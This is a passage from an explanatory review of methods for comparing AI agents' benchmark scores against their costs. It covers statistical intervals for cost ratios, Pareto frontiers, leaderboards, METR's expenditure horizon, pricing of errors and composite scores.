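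Xu and colleagues simulated what happens when people supervise an agent with success per unit of cost as the goal. One language model played an employee who supervised another model's work and decided when to accept it. Some of these simulated employees had instructions to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result as cheaply as possible. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

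| | Told to keep working | Told to economise |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium tasks solved | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |

Successes per token more than doubled and the overall success rate hardly changed, but success on hard tasks fell by more than a third. Two pairs of attempts illustrate why. In one, the agent's first repair was already correct, and asking for more checks used about 26,000 extra tokens without improving it. In the other, the first repair was wrong. The economising employee accepted it after 4,456 tokens, while the other employee asked about compatibility with existing code, which led the agent to fix the fault after a total of 30,901 tokens.

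The instructions prescribed behaviour as well as a goal. When the prompts gave only the goal, the gain in efficiency was small and uncertain. The loss on hard tasks did not appear in a separate experiment where both the employee and the agent could learn from the results of earlier tasks. There, the economising pairs solved 26.3% of hard tasks, compared with 21.1% for the others.

Developers who include cost in training can reward it in ways that don't encourage skipping. *xRouter* (2025) trains a model to decide which other models to call, using the reward

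success × (K − λ × cost)

where success is 0 or 1, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets how much cost matters. A failure earns zero whatever it cost, so giving up on a hard task is never better than trying it, provided a success would still earn a positive reward. The drawback is that spending on failed attempts carries no penalty.

*RubricSearch* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information, compares resource use only between fully correct runs on the same question. A failed run therefore gets no bonus for using few resources, and a correct run gets none just because the question needs few resources in every run. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) reduces the weight on efficiency for questions the agent usually gets wrong, so that it learns to answer them before it learns to use fewer resources. The accuracy condition in *Efficient Agents* was a similar safeguard.

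### How much costs vary

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two runs on the same task could differ by as much as a factor of 30 in tokens, but on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Cost varied much more between tasks than between runs of the same task. The distribution of average cost per task had a long right tail, and the most expensive task used about seven million more tokens than the cheapest.

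The long runs often failed. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. A few difficult tasks can therefore account for much of an agent's cost without adding to its score.

A few expensive tasks can make up most of the total cost, which makes the total sensitive to individual task attempts. If 95 tasks cost $0.20 each and five cost $10 each, the total is $69, of which the five expensive tasks account for $50. If one of those five costs $20 next time, cost per point rises by 14% at the same score. Reporting the median task cost of $0.20 would hide this variation, but the buyer still has to pay for the expensive tasks.

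Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured variation between runs more precisely, using 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, with 15 repeats of each setting. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.34, so roughly two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues found. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. Kimi K3 nearly always solved four of the five tasks, so costs may vary more on harder work.

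### Scores near zero

Uncertainty in the score matters most when the score is low. Suppose two agents each spend $50 on 100 pass-or-fail tasks:

| Tasks solved | Cost per success | 95% interval for the success rate | Implied cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 | 40% to 60% | $0.83 to $1.26 |
| 2 | $25 | 0.24% to 7.0% | $7 to $206 |

These intervals treat the $50 as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. One more success would lower the second agent's cost per success to $17, and one fewer would raise it to $50.

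An infinite ratio can be just as uncertain. In Wang and Huang's comparison, OpenCode's time per complete set of files is infinite because it produced no complete set in 18 tasks. An agent with a 15% success rate would fail 18 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time. With a 15% success rate, OpenCode would need 16 minutes per complete set, compared with about 32 for pi, so the data don't rule out that OpenCode is faster.

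### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a ratio would change with a different sample of tasks. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and divides their total cost by their total score. The evaluator repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting ratios form the interval. Each task's cost and score have to stay together in the draws, because failed tasks tend to cost more.

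If the agent ran several times on each task, the evaluator resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. Treating every run as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares costs over 40 tasks with three runs each and resamples the 40 tasks, not the 120 runs. With the intraclass correlations in Srinivasan and colleagues' data, 120 such runs would give about as precise an estimate of the success rate as 45 to 50 runs on separate tasks.

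Resampling only the runs within each task gives a different interval. It shows how much the ratio would change if the evaluator repeated the same benchmark, but not how well the result would hold for other tasks.

To compare two configurations, the evaluator draws the same tasks for both and divides one configuration's cost per point by the other's. If the interval for this quotient excludes 1, the difference is probably real. Using the same tasks removes much of the noise, because a task that is expensive for one configuration is often expensive for the other.

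The bootstrap can't estimate the uncertainty of a success rate from a sample with no successes. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that resampling only failures always gives a success rate of zero with no variation, which doesn't mean the agent could never succeed.

### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found an interval for the ratio of two means that also works when the denominator is small. It tests every possible ratio r. If r is the true cost per success, then cost minus r times the number of successes should average zero, apart from chance. The interval contains every r for which the observed average is close enough to zero:

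(c − r × s)² ≤ t² × (V_c − 2r × V_cs + r² × V_s)

Here c and s are the average cost and score per task, V_c and V_s are their squared standard errors, V_cs is the covariance of c and s, and t is about 1.98 for a 95% interval with 100 tasks.

Suppose an agent spends $100 on 100 tasks and solves 50, so c = 1, s = 0.5 and the cost per success is $2. If the cost per task has a standard deviation of $1, the standard errors are 0.10 for cost and about 0.05 for the score. Failures cost more than successes, so we assume a correlation of −0.3 between cost and score, which gives V_cs = −0.3 × 0.10 × 0.05 = −0.0015. Solving for r gives an interval from $1.44 to $2.77. Even after 100 tasks, then, an agent with a cost per success of $2.50 could be no worse than this one.

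The interval extends further above $2 than below it because a fall in the score raises the ratio more than an equal rise lowers it. The delta method, a simpler approximation, gives a symmetrical interval of $1.36 to $2.64.

Franz recommends the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap only when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean. On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, meeting this condition requires at least nine successes. With three or fewer successes, Fieller's interval has no upper limit, because a success rate of zero is still consistent with the data. In one published ratio that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the upper limits from all the other methods were below 10.

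This problem is more common with incremental costs, because they are divided by the difference between two scores, which can be close to zero even when both scores are high. In such cases, *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends looking at the extra cost and extra effect together instead of relying on an interval for their ratio.

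### How many tasks and repeats

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the difference and on how similarly the two configurations behave. A realistic case is two coding agents that run on the same tasks and each solve about 60% of them. This example assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.77, in the middle of Srinivasan and colleagues' range, and the variation between runs that Smékal measured. It also assumes that the standard deviation of cost across tasks equals the average cost, and that the two agents have a correlation of 0.8 in both their average cost on a task and their chance of solving it.

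The table shows roughly how many tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in cost per success at the usual 5% significance level:

| Difference in cost per success | One run per task | Three runs per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 710 | 640 |
| 25% | 200 | 130 | 115 |
| 100% | 21 | 14 | 12 |

Detecting a 25% difference between two agents takes 200 runs per agent with one run on each of 200 tasks, or 390 with three runs on each of 130 tasks. New tasks, if available, are therefore a better use of money than repeats. Even with unlimited repeats, the comparison would need about 95 tasks. If the two agents ran on different tasks, each would need about 580.

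Repeating each task is more useful when we only want to know which agent is cheaper on the benchmark's own tasks. About 105 runs per agent, such as three runs on each of 35 tasks, would then be enough to detect a 25% difference.

These figures treat cost and success as independent. Failures usually cost more than successes, which increases the number of tasks needed, as would a longer tail of expensive runs. By the same calculation, 40 tasks with three runs each would reliably detect only differences of about 50% or more. Many published costs per success differ by much more than that. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of six harnesses and three coding models in which tokens per solved task varied more than 20-fold. A few dozen tasks would be enough to confirm a gap that large, provided both configurations solve a fair share of them.

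## Other ways to compare score and cost

Cost per point ranks configurations without accounting for the buyer's needs. Other methods either don't produce a full ranking or require more information, such as a budget, a target score or the cost of a mistake.

### The Pareto frontier

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Evaluators can find it from the scores and costs alone, without deciding what a point is worth. The same configurations stay on the frontier if an evaluator moves the score's zero point or converts the score to a number of nines (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three), because those changes preserve the order of the scores.

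Agents A (40 points for $4), D (50 for $12), B (70 for $14) and C (80 for $40) are all on the frontier, since each scores more than every cheaper agent. A stricter version excludes D, because a buyer who sends a random fifth of the tasks to A and the rest to B also spends $12 per 100 tasks but scores 64 on average. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) draws the frontier as a convex curve, which leaves out configurations like D, because buyers can mix any two agents in this way. Health economists call the same rule extended dominance.

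A frontier usually leaves several candidates, and some may be useless. An agent that scored 1 and cost one cent would join the other four on the plain frontier, because no other agent is as cheap.

Mehta misapplies the definition twice in comparing six business agents. He or she marks ReAct-GPT-o3 as Pareto-optimal, although Domain-Tuned beats it on every measure in the table, including accuracy and cost per task. Mehta also writes that Plan-Execute dominates Reflexion, which is impossible because Reflexion has the highest accuracy of the six. On accuracy and cost, the frontier consists of Domain-Tuned, Plan-Execute, ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. The convex frontier excludes ReAct-GPT4, because a mixture of Plan-Execute and Reflexion would be more accurate for the same money.

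### Complex agents and simple retries

Kapoor and colleagues used a frontier to check whether complex coding agents were worth their price. Their benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in a version that supplies example tests for each one. They reran three agents: LDB, which debugs failing code; LATS, which explores alternative solutions; and Reflexion, which criticises its own attempts. They compared these agents with three much simpler strategies:

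- retry: call the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests
- warming: do the same, but make the model's output a little more random each time
- escalation: start with a small, cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure

Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best complex agent's. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation solved 85.0% for $0.27. Its cost per point was about an eighth of warming's, but warming solved about 13 more problems at an extra cost of only about 16 cents each.

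The complex agents' published gains may therefore have come from making more attempts rather than from planning or reflection. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques might still help on harder programming tasks. HumanEval also suits retries unusually well because its example tests provide a cheap way to check each attempt, which cost per success assumes is available.

The same paper argues that the right measure of cost depends on who is using it. Someone choosing a product needs the cost in dollars, while a researcher comparing models may prefer to measure computing power, because prices change and large companies can offer lower ones. Substitutes for price can mislead buyers. Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters, the ones that process each token, in place of price. The chart put Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B at about the same cost, but in June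 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Considering both score and cost can also improve an agent's design. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. This cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

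### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same group then built a leaderboard around these frontiers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The leaderboard plots accuracy against dollars and against tokens.

On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven frontiers, GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on four each, and DeepSeek R1 was on none. Higher reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

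These frontiers are convex and start at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a buyer can always choose not to use an agent. The next configuration on each frontier always has the lowest cost per point, since the line to it from the starting point is the steepest. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. Wherever it was both on the frontier and the cheapest to run, it also had the lowest cost per point. Its seven appearances on these frontiers therefore don't show that it was the best choice for most buyers.

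Measuring cost in tokens instead of dollars changes which models are on the frontier. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one. Buyers pay in dollars, but dollar costs are less stable than token counts because prices change. The price of o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

A small change in score can also remove a configuration from the Pareto frontier. The 2025 version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that o4-mini scores 27% on ScienceAgentBench and GPT-5 scores 30%, with o4-mini at about a fifth of the cost. In the 2026 conference version, both score 30%, so o4-mini dominates GPT-5. The comparison by cost per point changes little, with GPT-5's going from 4.5 times o4-mini's to five times.

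### Score at a fixed budget and cost at a fixed score

A frontier usually has one point for each configuration, but many agents can run on different budgets. METR classifies metrics by how they use the spending curve s(x), which relates score to budget. The most common metric compares scores at a fixed budget. Another compares the smallest budgets that reach a target score.

Agent G has the curve 100x/(x + 10) used earlier, and agent H has the curve 60x/(x + 2). H's score rises faster at first but never reaches 60.

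| Comparison | G | H | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $5 | 33 | 43 | H |
| Score at $10 | 50 | 50 | equal |
| Score at $40 | 80 | 57 | G |
| Cost of scoring 40 | $6.67 | $4.00 | H |
| Cost of scoring 55 | $12.22 | $22.00 | G |
| Cost of scoring 70 | $23.33 | never reached | G |

Both methods work well if the buyer already has a budget or a required score. Otherwise, the choice of budget or score may determine which agent wins. A budget that suits one generation of models can be too small or too large for the next. METR notes that evaluators sometimes limit spending because agents with a larger budget would all score too high to tell apart.

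Cost at a fixed score is useful for tracking prices over time, as in the work by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier. It misses progress in what the best agents can do, because it can't compare them with older agents that never reach the new scores.

Another option is to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that final score. This works for H, which is close to its limit at $40, but not for an agent that keeps improving. For those agents, METR suggests reporting how quickly the score rises with spending, for example as the number of points gained each time the budget doubles.

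### The area under the spending curve

An evaluator can avoid picking a single budget by averaging the score over all budgets up to a limit X:

average score = (1/X) × area under s(x) from 0 to X

SWE-Effi, a re-evaluation of software agents under limited resources, uses the area under a curve of score against budget. Dividing that area by the maximum budget, X, gives the average score a buyer could expect if their budget were equally likely to be any amount up to X. Measuring the whole curve takes more runs or repeated grading during each run.

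The ranking still depends on the cost limit. Up to $10, H averages 38.5 and G averages 30.7. Up to $40, G averages 59.8 and H averages 50.9. The ranking reverses at a limit of about $21.

The scale of the cost axis can also reverse the result. Researchers often plot spending on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width, which gives low budgets more weight. Between $1 and $40, G averages 61 and H averages 52 on a linear scale, but H leads by 43 to 41 on a logarithmic one. Neither scale is correct for every buyer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add that the areas under two curves aren't comparable if the curves cover different cost ranges.

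### Comparing agents with human spending

METR's expenditure horizon replaces the arbitrary budget or target with a human benchmark. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

horizon = the largest x for which s_agent(x) ≥ s_human(x)

If a person's score rises by one point for every k dollars, this condition is the same as x / s_agent(x) ≤ k. The horizon is then the largest budget at which the agent's cost per point is no higher than a person's.

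Like any average, the horizon doesn't show what the next point costs, so the agent with the longer horizon may save a buyer less money. If people charge $0.50 per point, G's horizon is $40 and H's is $28. But a buyer who can hand the work over to a person should do so once the agent's next point costs more than $0.50. G reaches that stage after $12.36 of spending, when it has done work worth $27.64, a saving of $15.28. H reaches it after $5.75 and saves $16.51.

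METR also defines this saving as a metric and considers it somewhat closer to an agent's economic value, but harder to explain and estimate. Calculating the saving requires assuming that a person can continue from the agent's work at the usual cost per point.

METR (2026) measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, participants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records with a combined speedup of 9.8%. METR combined such reports with a language model's estimates of the work behind the other records to estimate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

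Each of six agents then received up to $10,000 for model calls and computing. They started from a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR tested the results again, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR also recalculated the two highest under different assumptions about human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
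|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons vary far more than the assumed human cost does, and the two models swap ranks at $1,000. The $14,400 figure is also above the agents' spending limit, so it is extrapolated from the data. The table counts every measured gain, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from changes that worked only for this exact target.

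Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. The results are also of little use for judging current agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and newer models have since replaced those. An agent that beats people at every budget has no finite horizon. In that case, METR suggests dividing what it costs people to reach a fixed score by what it costs the agent.

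### Putting a price on errors and waiting

Zellinger and Thomson convert everything into dollars. For a system that answers every question, the expected total cost of a question is

C + λ_L × L + λ_E × e

where C is the model's cost, L is the time it takes, e is its error rate, λ_L is the price of waiting and λ_E is the price of an error. A further term can charge for questions the system declines to answer. The best system has the lowest total.

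Without the waiting term, this gives the same choice as the net value used earlier for agents A, B and C. A slower, more accurate system is worth using once the price of an error exceeds

(extra cost + λ_L × extra time) / reduction in error rate

One model might cost $0.03 more per question than another, take a minute longer per question and make 20 fewer errors per 100 questions. If waiting costs nothing, the more expensive model is worth using when an error costs more than $0.15. If waiting costs $10 a minute, that threshold rises to about $50.

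Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three models that didn't reason at length, on 500 of the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. They were the better choice once the cost of an error passed a threshold, which is $0.01 in the paper's abstract but $0.20 in its results section. With waiting priced at $10 a minute, the threshold is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results section.

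Even $0.20 is less than the cost of redoing a five-minute task at any wage above $2.40 an hour, so the paper recommends the most powerful model for most work that replaces human labour. Its own figures make that advice less convincing when a highly paid person has to wait for each answer.

The models in this test are now old and prices have fallen sharply, so the formula still applies to current models but the thresholds don't. Reasoning is also often a setting on one model, so the choice is how much to use. In the computer-use tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort cost $0.18 more per task than at low effort, took 37 seconds longer and scored 0.8 points more. If that small gain is real and each point represents 1% of the tasks, the higher setting pays for itself once a failure costs more than about $22, or about $800 if waiting costs $10 a minute.

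The method can also show that a weak model is useful in a larger system. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, in which a model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. The strong model alone usually did better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. But a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the strong model at error costs of up to $10,000. Llama performed poorly by itself but was good at recognising its own mistakes, and its cost per point alone would not show this. Llama also graded the answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour.

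### Composite scores

A composite score combines several measures with fixed weights. The CLEAR framework, which also uses accuracy per dollar, has a composite of this kind:

w_C × cost + w_L × latency + w_E × efficacy + w_A × assurance + w_R × reliability

The weights add up to 1, and each is 0.2 by default. Mehta uses min-max scaling for cost and latency, so the best agent gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others fall in between.

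Cost affects the composite much more than efficacy does, even though the measures have equal weights. Moving from the most expensive agent to the cheapest adds 0.20 to the composite, because scaling spreads cost over the full range from 0 to 1. Efficacy keeps its original values, which run from 0.687 to 0.741, so moving from the least accurate agent to the most accurate adds only 0.011.

Some evidence supports the composite. Mehta asked 15 people who lead AI projects in companies to rate how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with accuracy alone, 0.58 with accuracy and cost together, and 0.83 with all five measures. The study covered only six agents, but the result suggests that buyers care about reliability and compliance, which a ratio of cost to score does not measure.

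With min-max scaling, the comparison between two agents also depends on which other agents are included. *ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents for medical diagnosis and rates it with a Balanced Efficiency Score, which is scaled accuracy minus scaled processing time. The published scores don't match the paper's table of results. For example, the published score on the MedQA benchmark for a single model given a few worked examples is 0.00, but the formula gives 0.74 when applied to the accuracy and time reported for GPT-4o. The table below therefore applies the formula directly to those results.

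| Method | Accuracy | Time per question | Score with all eight methods | Score without self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no examples | 56.8% | 1.2 s | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| ColaCare, a team of agents | 79.9% | 56.7 s | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, had the lowest accuracy of the eight methods, at 49.7%. Removing it makes the single model the least accurate, so the single model's scaled accuracy falls to zero and ColaCare moves ahead of it, even though neither method's results have changed.

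The scaling implicitly sets how many seconds one point of accuracy is worth, and that rate depends on which methods are compared. With all eight methods, times span 69.1 seconds and accuracies span 30.5 points, so one point is worth 2.3 seconds. Without self-consistency, accuracies span only 23.4 points, so one point is worth 3.0 seconds. ColaCare needs 2.4 extra seconds for each extra point, which is too many at the first rate but acceptable at the second. Fixing the ends of both scales before the test would keep the rate constant, but someone would then have to choose it openly.

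Time per point doesn't have this flaw. The single model takes 0.02 seconds per point and ColaCare 0.71, whichever other methods take part.

### Penalties above a spending threshold

Instead of charging for every dollar, a score can ignore spending up to a threshold and subtract a penalty above it. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, uses such a score to develop agents automatically. For a batch of n problems, the score is

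(100/n) × (total quality − max(0, (c − τ)/λ))

where quality is between 0 and 1 for each problem, c is the average cost per problem, τ is the threshold and λ is the overspending that counts as one wrong answer. With a threshold of $0.08 and λ at $0.008, an agent that solves 16 of 20 problems at an average of $0.096 loses the equivalent of two answers. Its score is 70 instead of 80.

Penalizing only the cost above a threshold suits a developer who wants the most accurate agent within a budget. Savings below the threshold don't improve the score, so an agent that costs $0.01 ties with an equally accurate one that costs $0.07. The penalty, which gets steeper as λ shrinks, also has to be steep enough to keep agents within the budget. With λ at a third of the threshold, an early agent overspent by 14%. In 23 runs with λ at a tenth of the threshold or less, no final agent overspent.

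The formula doesn't penalize agents for using resources it leaves out. Time was one of these, and one agent made so many slow searches that it lost 21 points to timeouts.

Borthwick applied the penalty only during development and reported the finished agents' scores and costs separately. Different thresholds produced agents for different parts of the frontier. On 20 November 2026, these agents held six of the seven frontier positions on the leaderboard for DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and all five for PaperFindingBench, a test of searching scientific papers. The cheapest DS-1000 agent solved 73.7% of the problems at $0.002 each, and the most accurate solved 87.3% at $0.054. The most accurate agent costs over 20 times as much per point as the cheapest, but each additional problem it solves costs only about $0.38.

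### A list of candidates or a single winner

Zellinger and Thomson object that a frontier doesn't show which is better, a cheap model that makes mistakes or an expensive one that rarely does. That is true, but buyers who use a public leaderboard have different needs, so a single winner would be wrong for many of them. A frontier rules out the configurations that nobody should choose, and buyers who know what an error would cost them can choose among the rest.

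The opposite objection is that the price of an error is often a guess. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that an error in a medical diagnosis costs $333, based on the average cost of a malpractice claim and the chance that an error leads to one. They assume an error in one of every 100 diagnoses. At one in 20, the same calculation would give $67. The estimate also leaves out harm to patients who never sue.

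Errors on the same benchmark can also cost very different amounts. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details. Buyers would need to price these failures separately, and the evaluator would have to report how often each occurs.

A rough price is often enough because, as with agents A, B and C, the exact figure matters only near a threshold. Zellinger and Thomson recommend testing a range of prices, and they prove that trying every possible price produces the whole frontier under certain conditions. Evaluators can therefore publish the convex frontier with the incremental cost of each step, and buyers can choose an agent from it without revealing or even knowing their exact price.

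### When cost per point gives the same answer

If two configurations have equal scores, the cheaper one has the lower cost per point, dominates the other and is the better choice whatever price is put on an error, provided it is about as fast. In the computer-use tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort therefore ranks above the equally good but more expensive GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort under every method that counts money. Cost per point also agrees with the other methods when costs are equal and scores differ, or when one configuration is both cheaper and better.

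In other cases, whether the two methods agree depends on what a point is worth. Zellinger and Thomson describe the ratio of cost to accuracy as similar to their method with one fixed price of error for every use. The two methods pick the same winner if the value of a point equals the lowest cost per point in the comparison. Here that is A's cost of $0.10 per point. At that value, A's net value is zero, B's is −$7 and C's is −$32, so both methods pick A.

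The implied value of a point depends only on the agents being compared. If a new agent scored 20 for $1, that value would fall to $0.05 and the new agent would rank first, even for a buyer who loses $5 on every failure.
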